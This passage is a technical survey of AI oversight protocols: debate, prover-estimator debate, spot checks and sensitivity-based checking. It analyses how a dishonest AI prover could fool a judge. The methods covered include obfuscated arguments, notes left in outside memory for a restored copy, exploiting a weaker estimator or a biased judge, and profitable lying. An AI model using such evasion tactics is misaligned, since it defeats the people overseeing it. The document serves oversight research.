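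The guarantee fails if a cheating prover can store information anywhere outside the restored state. An AI agent that can write to a file, send a message or edit a web page could leave a note about an earlier question for its next copy to read. It might also use a clock to work out how long the review has been going on. The saved state has to include the model's source of randomness, or two copies could give different answers to the same question by chance. The oracle must not carry information from one copy to the next either, which a person who remembers the previous question might do, but a database that always gives the same answer would not.

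The judge therefore has to control everything the prover can write to and read from. This is realistic for a model that answers questions in a sealed environment, but much harder for an agent whose work depends on the internet. Guan and colleagues also assume that saving and restoring use no resources, although copying the state of a large model before every request would take time.

### What each design assumes about a second AI

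*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes another way to do without an opponent. Whoever answers a question adds a digital signature to the answer. The prover can then show that it used genuine answers, and the judge can confirm this without asking the questions again. The computation doesn't have to be robust, because the prover can't forge even one answer.

This design is meant mainly for confidential data. A drug company, for example, may want to prove that a secret molecule passed its laboratory tests. Without signatures, a partner who wanted to check a test result would need the molecule, and could then work out its structure. Signatures suit a laboratory or a database, but they save no human labor when the oracle is a person. The other designs need little human labor because the prover predicts what people would say and the judge asks people only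 a few questions. With signatures, someone has to answer every question in the computation, because a person can't sign a prediction.

| Design | Second AI | Other assumptions | Questions that people answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Honest, and able to carry out the whole computation | The judge is right about the disputed step | One, if answers are not random |
| Spot checks with a fingerprint | None | Robust computation, unbroken cryptography | About 3/ε for 95% detection |
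| Spot checks with rewinding | None | Robust computation, no memory outside the restored state | About 3/ε for 95% detection |
| Signed answers | None | Honest signer, secure signatures | All of them |

In all four designs the judge follows fixed rules instead of learning in training what to accept.

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two AIs of equal ability, one of which is truthful. Doubly-efficient debate does not require equal ability, since the honest side can beat an opponent with unlimited computing power as long as the honest side can carry out the computation itself. The need for truthfulness is harder to remove. Two copies of the same model may overlook the same error, or both may have learned not to point out certain errors. If the opponent fails to object to 20% of false claims, the judge accepts those claims, however carefully she checks the steps the opponent does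 dispute.

Random checks don't have this weakness, but they can't replace the opponent when a single step matters. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, a New York official who gained enormous power by putting a few key phrases in laws that legislators passed without understanding them. If a law has 5,000 phrases and three of them are traps, 299 random checks have only about a 17% chance of finding one. An opponent who knew the law as well as Moses did could point out the traps if it wanted to.

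## Making the prover show where its opponent is wrong

Writing out the whole argument prevents obfuscation, but many arguments are too long for that. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, goes back to expanding one branch at a time, but makes the prover find the error. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and its opponent, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low.

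*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary for a general audience, compares this to reviewing a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't locate them, and the author probably can't either. A critic who had to name a bug would lose. An estimator can instead say that each part has a 10% chance of being broken, and the author then has to show that this doubt is unreasonable, for example with tests.

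### The rounds and the rewards

The designer fixes two numbers in advance: d, the number of times the prover will split a claim, and ρ (rho), which limits how sensitive an argument may be to errors in its parts. The prover then says whether the original claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability p that it is. A random draw comes up "true" with probability p, and the prover earns 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw matches its answer.

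The splitting rounds count down from k = d to k = 1. In each of them:

1. The prover says that p is too low (a = 1), too high (a = −1) or about right (a = 0). It also splits the current claim into q subclaims. An agreed rule, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true", determines the claim from the subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
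3. A random draw picks one combination according to these probabilities. The rule turns it into a conclusion M, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The prover earns a × (M − p) / ρ^k.
4. The prover picks one subclaim to continue with. The estimator's probability for that subclaim becomes the new p.

After the last split, the prover again says whether p is too low, too high or about right. The judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true (O = 1) or false (O = 0), and the prover earns a × (O − p). The estimator's score is the negative of the prover's total. A copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence, to keep the prover from tailoring it to how the debate went.

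The third step checks whether the estimator is consistent. Suppose it gave the claim a 20% chance, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply a 70% chance. A prover that called the 20% estimate too low earns half the stake on average, and one that called it too high loses the same amount.

With ρ = 4 and two splits, the stakes are:

| Stage | Stake |
|---|---|
| Opening answer | 1/64 |
| First split | 1/16 |
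| Second split | 1/4 |
| Judge's ruling | 1 |

The judge rules once, on one small subclaim, and never accepts or rejects the original claim. The default is instead built into the payoffs, because a prover that cannot show the estimator is wrong receives less than it would have by giving the right answer at the start.

### Ten subclaims, one of them false

Suppose the prover asserts a false claim. It splits the claim into ten subclaims that must all hold. It follows the recipe for obfuscated arguments, so exactly one subclaim is false and neither AI has any idea which. It then picks one of the ten and splits it into ten more in the same way.

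The estimator correctly assigns p = 0 to the original claim, which is false. The opening draw comes up "false", and the prover earns nothing. After the first split, the estimator assigns probability 1 to exactly one subclaim being false, and gives each subclaim an equal chance of being false. These estimates make the conclusion certainly false, which agrees with p = 0, so the prover again earns nothing.

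Each subclaim now has a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks a true one nine times out of ten, and the estimator is then off by only 1/10. After the second split, the estimator assigns a 90% probability to all ten new subclaims being true, and a 1% probability to each being the only false one. This agrees with the earlier 90%, so again there is no inconsistency to exploit. Each new subclaim has a 99% chance of being true, and when the prover picks a true one, the estimator is off by 1/100.

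If the prover says "too low" before the judge's ruling, it earns 0.01 in 99 debates out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, averaging zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. Admitting at the start that the claim was false would have earned it 1/64, or about 0.016. Training on these payoffs therefore favors the admission, even though in 99 debates out of 100 the judge looks at a true subclaim and learns nothing about the flaw.

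A critic facing the same argument would have to guess which of the 100 final subclaims was false, whereas the estimator only has to be as uncertain about them as the prover is.

### Why one probability per subclaim is not enough

The estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers because a prover could exploit separate probabilities. Suppose the estimator could give only one probability for each of ten subclaims, and the protocol treated them as independent. With 0.9 for each subclaim, the implied chance that all ten hold is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The estimator had put that chance at 0%, so a prover that answered "too low" would collect 0.35 times the stake, even though each of the ten values is reasonable.

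Lowering the estimates doesn't help. If the estimator gives each subclaim a probability of 50%, the conclusion gets only 0.1%, but the prover can pick any subclaim and claim that its estimate is too low. The prover will be right nine times out of ten and gain an average of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4 times the stake. The estimator needs a way to express that the subclaims depend on each other, so that one of them is false but nobody knows which.

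The 2025 version of the protocol did this with conditional probabilities. Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The first is true with probability 9/10. If it is true, the false one is among the remaining nine, so the second is true with probability 8/9. If the first two are true, the third is true with probability 7/8, and so on down to 0 for the last. The product of these probabilities is 0, which is the correct probability that all ten subclaims are true.

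That version had an error in its main theorem because it measured an argument's sensitivity by changes in these conditional probabilities. If all ten subclaims are true, the estimate for each subclaim taken alone is off by only 10 percentage points, but the last conditional probability is 0 when it should be 1. Three researchers who later joined as coauthors found and fixed the error. In the revised version of July 2026, the estimator gives the whole joint distribution, and the definition of sensitivity uses the overall probability of each subclaim.

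### How a true claim wins

An estimator can also misreport its probability. Suppose the original claim is true and the prover says so, but the estimator assigns it a probability of 0%. With ρ = 4 and two splits, the prover loses its opening reward of 1/64. An honest prover must be able to recover more than that later.

Whether the prover can show where the estimator is wrong depends on the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, which is true because two-thirds of them did. Suppose 40 of 60 studies are favorable and the estimator gives the claim a probability of 0%. To be consistent, it has to treat at least 10 of the 40 as flawed, which leaves at most 30 of 60 and no majority. It can spread the doubt evenly by treating a random 10 as flawed, which gives each of the 40 a probability of 75%. The prover can then pick any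 of them and say "too low". The estimator's error has shrunk from 100 percentage points to 25, and it can't shrink further in this round.

*Stability* is a limit on this shrinkage. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every joint distribution the estimator might give,

if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

The drug claim is stable with ρ = 4. If the estimator is wrong by 100 points about the claim, it must be wrong by at least 25 points about some study. If that study is split in the same way, the estimator must be wrong by at least 6.25 points about one of the study's parts.

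To make up for this, the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. If the estimator becomes truthful right after the first split, its new estimates contradict its old one by 100 points at a stake of 1/16. If it waits until the second split, the contradiction shrinks to 25 points, but the stake rises to 1/4. If it lies to the end, the judge exposes an error of at least 6.25 points at a stake of 1. In each case it loses at least 1/16, four times what it saved by lying. If every stage had a stake of 1/64, an estimator that lied to the end could lose as little as 1/1,024, which is less than it saved.

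In general, an estimator that lies completely about the original claim gains at most 1/ρ^(d+1) and loses at least 1/ρ^d. It therefore does best by telling the truth, and the honest prover collects its opening reward.

The estimator can use the same figures on a true claim as it did against the obfuscated argument. Suppose the claim rests on ten subclaims, all of which must hold, and each of those rests on ten more. The estimator gives the claim a 0% chance of being true, then gives each of the ten subclaims a 10% chance of being false, and later gives each of the next ten a 1% chance of being false. Its error shrinks from 100 points to 10 and then to 1, so it loses only 0.01 when the judge rules, which is less than the 0.016 it saved. The honest prover earns 0.01 from the true claim, compared with the 0 that the dishonest prover earned from a false one. This difference shrinks as the debate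 gets longer, and is 0.00001 with five splits. Against this estimator, a prover that knew the claim was true would earn more by calling it false, at least until the estimator adapted.

Setting ρ to 10 would make the argument stable. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows like ρ^d, where d is the number of successive splits. With five splits, that is about 1,000 debates for ρ = 4 and 100,000 for ρ = 10. At ρ = 10, the signal would come no sooner than if one of the 100,000 final subclaims were picked at random in each debate.

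An honest prover needs only one stable way to split its claim. In the software example, it could use overlapping tests, so that the code probably works even if the estimator is uncertain about any one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that claims with only unstable arguments might come mainly from areas such as mathematics, where each step is essential. They suggest that provers could be required to give computer-checked proofs in those areas, with debate used for claims that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence.

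### What the theorem guarantees

The completeness guarantee has two conditions. The prover's way of splitting the claim must be ρ-stable, and the prover must know the right answer to every subclaim that could come up. If each condition holds on all but a fraction γ of questions, the prover has a strategy that, on at least 1 − 2γ of them, earns an average of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

whatever the estimator does and however much computing power it has.

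The soundness guarantee needs neither condition. For every strategy the prover might use, honest or not, there is an estimator with limited computing power that holds the prover's average payoff to at most

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. Stability is therefore necessary for true claims to win, but not for false ones to lose.

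A designer can use the two formulas to judge the result of training from the prover's payoff. With ρ = 4 and two splits, a prover that is always right can get 0.0156 per debate. If the trained prover's average payoff is 0.0125 and η is 0.001, it answers at least 64 × (0.0125 − 0.001), or about 74%, of the questions correctly. If the payoff is close to zero, the designer can tell that something has gone wrong, but not whether the prover is lying or lacks stable arguments. The calculation also assumes that the estimator is about as good as the one in the theorem, because a dishonest prover could get a higher payoff against a badly trained estimator and look honest.

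To guarantee that the trained prover is right more than 95% of the time in the same setup, Brown-Cohen and colleagues need each condition to hold on all but about one question in 6,400. The requirement is this strict because the prover earns only 1/64 for a right answer but could lose far more on a question where it has no stable argument, so a few such questions could outweigh many right answers.

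Soundness also holds only on average over the questions used in training, so a dishonest prover may do well on particular ones. The later protocol by Li and colleagues gives a guarantee for each question.

### How the estimator keeps up with the prover

An estimator with limited computing power may not be able to do this. The subclaims may be too hard for it to solve, and its uncertainty may lack the simple pattern it had in the example with ten equally suspicious subclaims.

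Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by requiring only that the estimates be *indistinguishable* from the truth for this prover, meaning that the prover can't, on average, tell answers drawn from the estimator's probabilities from the real answers. In the dispute over RSA-2048, the estimator could give each range of numbers some chance of containing a prime factor without having to find one. A prover that can't find the factors either couldn't identify which of these probabilities were wrong.

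The proof builds such an estimator by correcting it repeatedly:

1. Start by giving all 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims the same probability.
2. Look for a test, using a few runs of the prover, whose average result differs by at least δ between the estimator's answers and the real ones.
3. If there is one, shift the probabilities in the direction that reduces the difference, and go back to step 2.
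4. If there isn't, stop.

Any strategy that let the prover profit from the estimator's errors would provide such a test. When no tests remain, the prover can therefore earn only a small multiple of δ in each round, apart from its opening reward. This kind of correction is known as online gradient descent, and by a standard result the process ends after on the order of 2^q / δ² corrections. That number doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by making them harder.

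The bound on the estimator's size grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, q. The estimator has to handle all 2^q combinations three times, in the number of corrections, in each correction and in writing out the result, so the bound contains a factor of 2^(3q). This factor is 512 for three subclaims, about a billion for ten, and about 10¹⁸ for twenty. In theory this counts as a modest increase because q stays fixed as the questions get longer, but in practice it limits the guarantee to claims split into a handful of parts. The 60 drug studies could not all appear in one round, and dividing them into smaller groups would add rounds and shrink the prover's reward.

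Nobody can carry out the procedure either, because step 2 compares the estimates with the real answers, which are unknown. The procedure proves that a small enough estimator exists, but training would have to find one from the results of debates alone.

The argument also requires the estimator to be at least as capable as the prover. When a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary asked what happens if only the prover can locate the flaw, Irving replied that the protocol assumes two copies of the same model, or similar ones, and would fail if the prover were much stronger. In the example with ten subclaims, if only the prover could tell which subclaims were false, it could follow them down to the last one, to which the estimator assigns 99%, and answer "too high". It would earn 0.99 for exposing the flaw in its own argument, about 63 times the reward for reporting at the start that the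 claim was false.

### Pooling evidence to make an argument stable

The 2025 version offered a general way to get stable arguments. If each of the small claims at the bottom of an argument has enough independent pieces of evidence, the prover can settle each claim by a majority vote of its evidence, a method John von Neumann used to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. If each piece has a 5% chance of being misleading and the errors are independent, the majority of 21 pieces will be misleading about one time in a billion.

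*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, works out what happens when errors in the evidence are not independent. As with repeated checks by the same judge, adding more evidence doesn't remove an error that all the pieces share. If the correlation between errors is even 0.01, which is far too small to notice by checking the pieces one by one, any amount of evidence is worth no more than 100 independent pieces. A prover that chooses its own evidence can also choose which weakness the pieces share.

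The post suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates with the same prover and refusing to trust the vote if the correlation is too high. It concedes that a patient prover could behave well until it had a good record.

The revised definition of stability makes pooling less useful, because the estimator may treat pieces of evidence as likely to fail together. Suppose a true claim has ten necessary steps, each with 21 pieces of evidence behind it. The estimator can treat exactly one step, equally likely to be any of the ten, as having 21 misleading pieces. Every piece then has a 90% chance of being sound, but the conclusion has a probability of zero, just as it would without the extra evidence. Pooling still works when the evidence bears directly on the conclusion, as in the drug example, where a 5% chance that all 40 favorable studies share a flaw lowers the probability of the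 conclusion by only 5 percentage points.

If a judge knew that the evidence for one step was independent of the rest, the protocol could forbid the estimator from claiming otherwise. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a person who sees even three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent.

### Does this solve the problem of obfuscated arguments?

Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary but called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading". She thought the result shouldn't much change anyone's opinion about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break claims into parts. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every suspicious argument. She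 also didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original post.

The RSA-2048 example supports Barnes. The honest debater's proof that the number is composite fails if any step fails, so it is unstable in the same way as the dishonest argument about ranges. The difference is that the debaters can quickly tell whether a lemma proposed for the proof is right. Barnes would like a protocol that distinguishes these cases and accepts long, fragile arguments if the debaters would know where to look for a flaw.

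Her other hope is that the problem is rare. It may be hard to build obfuscated arguments for most claims, or there may usually be a short, stable argument for anything the debaters know. She thought it plausible that the honest debaters in the physics experiments could have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. But counterexamples seemed easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations.

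Irving agreed with her. He said the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem, and that his group wanted to run more debates with people and build datasets designed to provoke obfuscation. Barnes favored using well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and testing whether they get the right answer very reliably rather than whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

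Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, disagreed about how much had changed. He thought that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments hadn't realized that these need only be a problem for completeness, and that the result should be significant for them. He also proposed a test of how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, but the judge doesn't. They debate whether the proof uses some other theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a correct but unusual proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural, and it isn't clear what would count as independent evidence for that.

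Ignoring every suspicious argument would exclude stable arguments along with fragile ones, since both can be long. Prover-estimator debate excludes only the fragile ones, without needing a judge who can recognize them. This improves completeness, but how much depends on how many of the claims that matter have stable arguments, which nobody has measured. Barnes noted that the 2025 definition seemed to rule out any argument in which errors can add up. The revised definition allows some accumulation but reduces the reward in return.

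Another commenter asked what happens if the judge is biased, for example by finding claims with a positive tone more believable. Because the prover writes the subclaims, it could exploit the bias, and the estimator would lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving called this a big issue that the protocol doesn't address.

### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play both the prover and the estimator. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover defended a proposed answer by splitting it into subclaims, and the estimator gave each subclaim a probability. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, took the judge's place and decided by majority vote whether subclaims were true.

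Both players started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with the estimator updated in every iteration and the prover in every fifth. This schedule follows Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice to update the estimator several times for each prover update.

Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the error in its probabilities kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave a probability close to 50% every time, although it was given the passage.

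Guan and Hou's measurements are too weak to support their conclusion that the players settled into degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses, and that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. The prover barely changed in about 20 updates, so it hadn't learned to exploit anything, and its training can't show where the protocol's incentives would lead. Guan and Hou themselves list model size among the limitations, along with shallow debates and the lack of any test for obfuscation.

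Guan and Hou also changed the rewards. In the original protocol, the estimator's score is the opposite of the prover's, so the estimator learns to remove the errors that the prover can find. They instead trained the estimator on the *Brier score*, the squared difference between each probability and the right answer. They rewarded the prover for exposing bad estimates and for splitting claims in ways that led to correct final answers.

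The Brier score rewards honest probabilities, and it gave the estimator more help than the original protocol would, because the estimator received the right answers for subclaims throughout the debate, not just for the last one. The estimator still didn't improve, which suggests that these models couldn't yet judge the subclaims at all. Guan and Hou recommend first checking that the judge's labels are reliable and the subclaims make sense, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then letting the two compete.

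## Rejecting arguments that hang on every step

Prover-estimator debate discourages fragile arguments through its payoffs. Li and colleagues propose a blunter protocol, in which a prover loses at once if a few errors could too easily overturn its argument. The opponent works out from the argument's structure where an error would have to be and checks there at random, without estimating probabilities or needing to know which subclaims are false.

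In their example, an AI system has to defend a statistical assumption it made in a social science research project. The assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers on the question support it. Suppose the system claims that 66 of 99 papers do. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 are misreported. An opponent who checks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of finding a false report. If the system had claimed 50 of 99, a single false report could have produced the majority, and a random check would have only a 2% chance of finding it.

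### Fractional block sensitivity

To extend this reasoning beyond majorities, suppose a prover splits a claim into subclaims and answers each "true" or "false". An agreed rule turns the answers into a conclusion. A set of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if flipping all of its answers and no others changes the conclusion.

The simplest measure of fragility is the number of sensitive blocks that fit side by side without sharing a subclaim. If 5 of 7 papers support a claim, changing any two of the five removes the majority. Two such pairs fit, with one paper left over. *Fractional block sensitivity* lets blocks overlap. It gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B and asks how large the total can be if the blocks containing any one subclaim have a combined weight of at most 1:

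maximize Σ_B w_B
subject to Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1 for every subclaim i, and w_B ≥ 0.

The five papers form ten pairs, and each paper belongs to four of them. Every pair can therefore have a weight of 1/4, for a total of 2.5.

This is a linear program, and it has a *dual*, a second program with the same optimum. The dual gives weights t_i to the subclaims:

minimize Σ_i t_i
subject to Σ_{i in B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B, and t_i ≥ 0.

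We can treat these weights as units of inspection effort. Every set of errors that could overturn the conclusion must receive at least one unit in total, and the program finds the smallest total that achieves this. Half a unit on each of the five papers is enough, so the total is again 2.5. If the conclusion is wrong, at least one of those 2.5 units is on false answers. An inspector who picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight therefore finds a false one at least 40% of the time.

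Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, credit two groups with independently introducing the measure. They also note that it equals, up to a constant factor, the number of entries a randomized checker has to read to verify an untrusted list.

| Prover's answers | Fewest errors that overturn the conclusion | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | 66/17, or about 3.9 |
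| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 50 |
| All n steps of a proof are right | 1 | n |

In the top row, a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers gives every sensitive block a total weight of at least 1. As the number of papers grows with the same two-thirds majority, the value approaches 4. In the other two rows, each supporting paper or step is a sensitive block by itself, so each needs a weight of 1.

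A few essential steps do little harm. Suppose the assumption is justified only if most papers support it and the AI system's data also resemble the data in those papers. The extra condition needs one unit of its own, which raises the sensitivity from 3.9 to 4.9. An opponent following the weights would check that condition about a fifth of the time.

### The rounds

The designer chooses a limit ρ on sensitivity and a number of rounds d. The prover begins by saying whether the original claim is true. Each round then has three steps:

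1. The prover splits the current claim into subclaims and answers each one. If the agreed rule doesn't turn these answers into the prover's own answer for the current claim, the prover loses.
2. The opponent computes the sensitivity of the rule at these answers. If it exceeds ρ, the prover loses.
3. Otherwise, the opponent picks subclaim i with probability t_i / Σ_j t_j, and the prover has to defend its answer to that subclaim in the next round.

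After d rounds, the judge answers the one remaining subclaim. The prover wins if its answer matches the judge's.

An opponent who calls an argument too sensitive must prove it, and can do so by listing weighted blocks that satisfy the first linear program and whose weights add up to more than ρ. Anyone can check the sum, but finding the weights may take longer. Ten subclaims have at most 1,023 sensitive blocks, but 99 subclaims can have about 6 × 10²⁹. Majorities and conjunctions are regular enough that their blocks don't have to be listed, but the test could be slow for an arbitrary rule over many subclaims.

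The guarantee also needs a sound rule for accepting splits. If the prover could split a false claim into true subclaims that don't support it, the opponent would find nothing wrong with any of them. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the rule rejects every split in which correct answers to the subclaims would give the wrong conclusion, and that people can easily confirm this. The rule may also reject valid splits that are hard to confirm, so some true claims could fail before anyone measures their sensitivity.

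### How often the opponent catches a lie

Suppose the prover's answer to the current claim is wrong, and its split passes both tests. Let B be the set of subclaims it has answered wrongly. B can't be empty, because correct answers to all the subclaims would have led the rule to the correct answer for the claim. Correcting the answers in B changes the conclusion, so B is a sensitive block, and its weights add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ. The probability that the opponent picks a subclaim in B is therefore

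Σ_{i in B} t_i / Σ_j t_j ≥ 1/ρ.

If it does, the prover starts the next round defending another wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies. With probability at least

(1/ρ)^d = ρ^−d,

the prover is still defending a wrong answer when the judge rules, or has already lost by failing a test.

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, each run catches a lie with probability at least 1/64, even if the prover has learned from earlier runs. So 191 runs catch it with probability at least 95%. They need at most 191 human answers, one per run, which is far fewer than the 99³ = 970,299 final subclaims in the full argument if every split has 99 subclaims.

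A single run offers almost no protection, because the prover wins whenever the opponent fails to reach a false subclaim, which can happen in 63 runs out of 64. Each run therefore accepts by default. Protection comes from repeating the protocol and from the sensitivity test, which rejects by default any argument that repetition couldn't check in reasonable time. Without the test, a prover could make every split a conjunction of 99 subclaims with one false answer. The opponent would then catch the prover about once in 970,299 runs, and would need about 2.9 million runs for a 95% chance of doing so.

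Repetition also makes it more likely that an honest mistake will defeat a true claim. The theorem guarantees that a truthful prover with a suitable argument always wins, assuming that neither the prover nor the judge ever errs. If they disagree by mistake on 1% of the final subclaims, a true claim passes all 191 runs only about 15% of the time. The judge could tolerate a few failures, but would then have to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of about 1.6%, which takes more than 4,000 runs to do with 95% reliability.

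### What improves on prover-estimator debate

An estimator has to be about as capable as the prover, or the prover can exploit flaws that the estimator misses. The new protocol doesn't have this requirement. Its bound holds however much computing power the prover has, because the opponent's choices depend only on the rule and the prover's stated answers. An ordinary program with its own source of randomness could therefore make those choices, and unlike a trained opponent, it couldn't learn to steer true claims towards the judge's mistakes.

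The guarantee also holds for each question separately. Suppose a prover answers 999 of 1,000 questions truthfully and lies on the one that matters most. In prover-estimator debate, the lie barely changes the prover's average payoff, and the soundness guarantee does not cover that question. Under the per-question guarantee, 191 runs on that question catch the lie with at least 95% probability, whatever the prover did on the other 999.

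Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both sides, which is only loosely true for the opponent. In a single run, an opponent that knows where the error is does better by going straight to it than by choosing at random, as the strategy prescribes. Over enough runs, the prescribed strategy is almost certain to succeed without adapting to the prover.

Honesty is the prover's dominant strategy only if the truth has an argument that passes the test. Suppose the correct answer is "yes", but the only argument for it is a conjunction of 1,000 steps. A prover that says "yes" loses every time. If it says "no" and invents a two-thirds majority of papers at each level, it can win up to 63 runs out of 64. Even if the reward depends on winning all 191 runs, lying can succeed up to 5% of the time, while telling the truth never does. Training on many such questions would teach the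 prover to lie, so a designer would need to let it abstain and reward abstaining more than a 5% chance of winning is worth.

### Why no checker can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. They combine the opponent and the judge into one *checker*, which sees the whole argument, can talk to the prover, and can ask the human-judgment oracle m questions in any order.

The proof generalizes the earlier argument about the contract, in which a prover could hide one bad passage from any judge who was unlikely to ask about it. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, some set of errors overturns the original claim and has at most an m/ρ^d chance of meeting one of the checker's questions. A checker that always accepts true claims and accepts false ones with probability at most δ therefore needs

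m ≥ (1 − δ) ρ^d.

For ρ = 4, three rounds and δ = 5%, the minimum is 61 questions. The protocol's 191 are about three times as many.

The lower bound counts questions from both the opponent and the judge, so it doesn't contradict protocols in which the judge does very little. In doubly-efficient debate, a person answers only one question, but the opponent has to work through all 970,299 final subclaims. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, an opponent with unlimited power could identify the one false step in a 1,000-step argument with about ten bits. The lower bound applies only to opponents that can't find the false step without asking questions.

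The theorem also assumes that the oracle is a black box, so that any pattern of answers is possible and one answer reveals nothing about the next. If all the final subclaims were the same question reworded, one answer would settle them all, so the theorem requires them to be different. Real judgments are partly predictable from one another. A lawyer who accepts one confidentiality clause will usually accept another with almost the same wording, and an AI that can predict such patterns may need to ask fewer questions. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could fully read the "code" behind human judgment, but they suggest that a weaker assumption might lead to better protocols.

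The proof also treats the prover's argument as fixed, so it doesn't show that a different argument for the same claim would be equally hard to check.

### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

The stability condition in prover-estimator debate is equivalent to low fractional block sensitivity. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this by treating the estimator's probabilities as weights. If each subclaim may be wrong with probability at most ε, the estimator can give each sensitive block B a probability ε × w_B of being wrong. The chance that the conclusion is wrong is then at most ε times the sensitivity, so a split into subclaims is ρ-stable exactly when its sensitivity is at most ρ.

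Chen and colleagues require robustness for spot checks on a single prover. This is stricter than requiring low sensitivity because robustness treats all answers alike. An ε-robust computation has a sensitivity of at most 1/ε, but a computation with low sensitivity may have almost no robustness.

| | Robustness | Stability | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Share of answers that can change without changing the result | How much small doubts about subclaims can add up | How easily an error that matters can escape a well-aimed random check |
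| What it applies to | A whole computation | One split | One split |
| 66 of 99 papers | 16% | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| The same majority plus one essential condition | 0% | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers | 0% | 50 | 50 |
| All of 99 steps | 0% | 99 | 99 |
| If the condition fails | The judge may accept a false claim | An honest prover may lose its reward | The prover loses at once |

The 0% entries mean that one wrong answer can overturn the result. For the majority with an essential condition, uniform spot checks would find a lie about that condition only 1% of the time, whereas weighted checks test that condition 20% of the time.

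The bottom row matters most to a designer. Spot checks assume robustness, so they can let false claims through when a computation is wrongly believed to be robust. Prover-estimator debate stays sound without stability, and the sensitivity protocol tests whether its condition holds. In these two designs, a fragile argument can lead the overseer to reject a true claim but doesn't weaken the protection against false ones.

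### Which true arguments fail the test

Long proofs fail because every step is essential, and grouping the steps only partly helps. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a prover can divide 64 steps into four groups of 16, each of those into four groups of 4, and each of those into single steps. Every split is a conjunction of four subclaims, so it passes the test. A proof with 65 essential steps can't pass however the prover arranges it, because sensitivities at most multiply when one rule's output feeds into another, as Kulkarni and Tal note.

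The protocol also saves no work on the proofs it admits. A person who read all 64 steps would be certain to find any error, whereas the protocol needs 191 answers to find it 95% of the time. For 1,000 steps, a designer could allow five rounds but would then need about 3,070 runs. Raising ρ from 4 to 10 admits more arguments of every kind but increases the number of runs over three rounds from 191 to 2,995.

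When an argument depends on every step, asking several people about each step doesn't make it less sensitive to a single false one. A second complete proof doesn't help either. To fake two proofs of 100 steps each, a prover needs one false step in each, so checking one step at random still finds a false one only 1 time in 100.

Restating an argument works when the evidence bears directly on the conclusion and the conclusion would survive losing much of that evidence. The prover can sometimes make this possible by claiming less. The claim "The program passes all 1,000 tests" has a sensitivity of 1,000. If the prover instead claims that the program passes at least 900 of the tests, and defends this by saying that it passes all of them, the sensitivity falls to 1,000/101, or about 9.9, because the claim is false only if at least 101 tests are misreported. The weaker claim is enough for a program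 that recommends films, but not for one that controls a pacemaker, where failing even one test could matter.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a program check the mathematical parts of an argument. A proof of 1,000 steps then becomes a single subclaim, that the program accepts the proof, and adds only 1 to the sensitivity of the larger argument. This isn't possible when the steps depend on human judgment, as in the contract.

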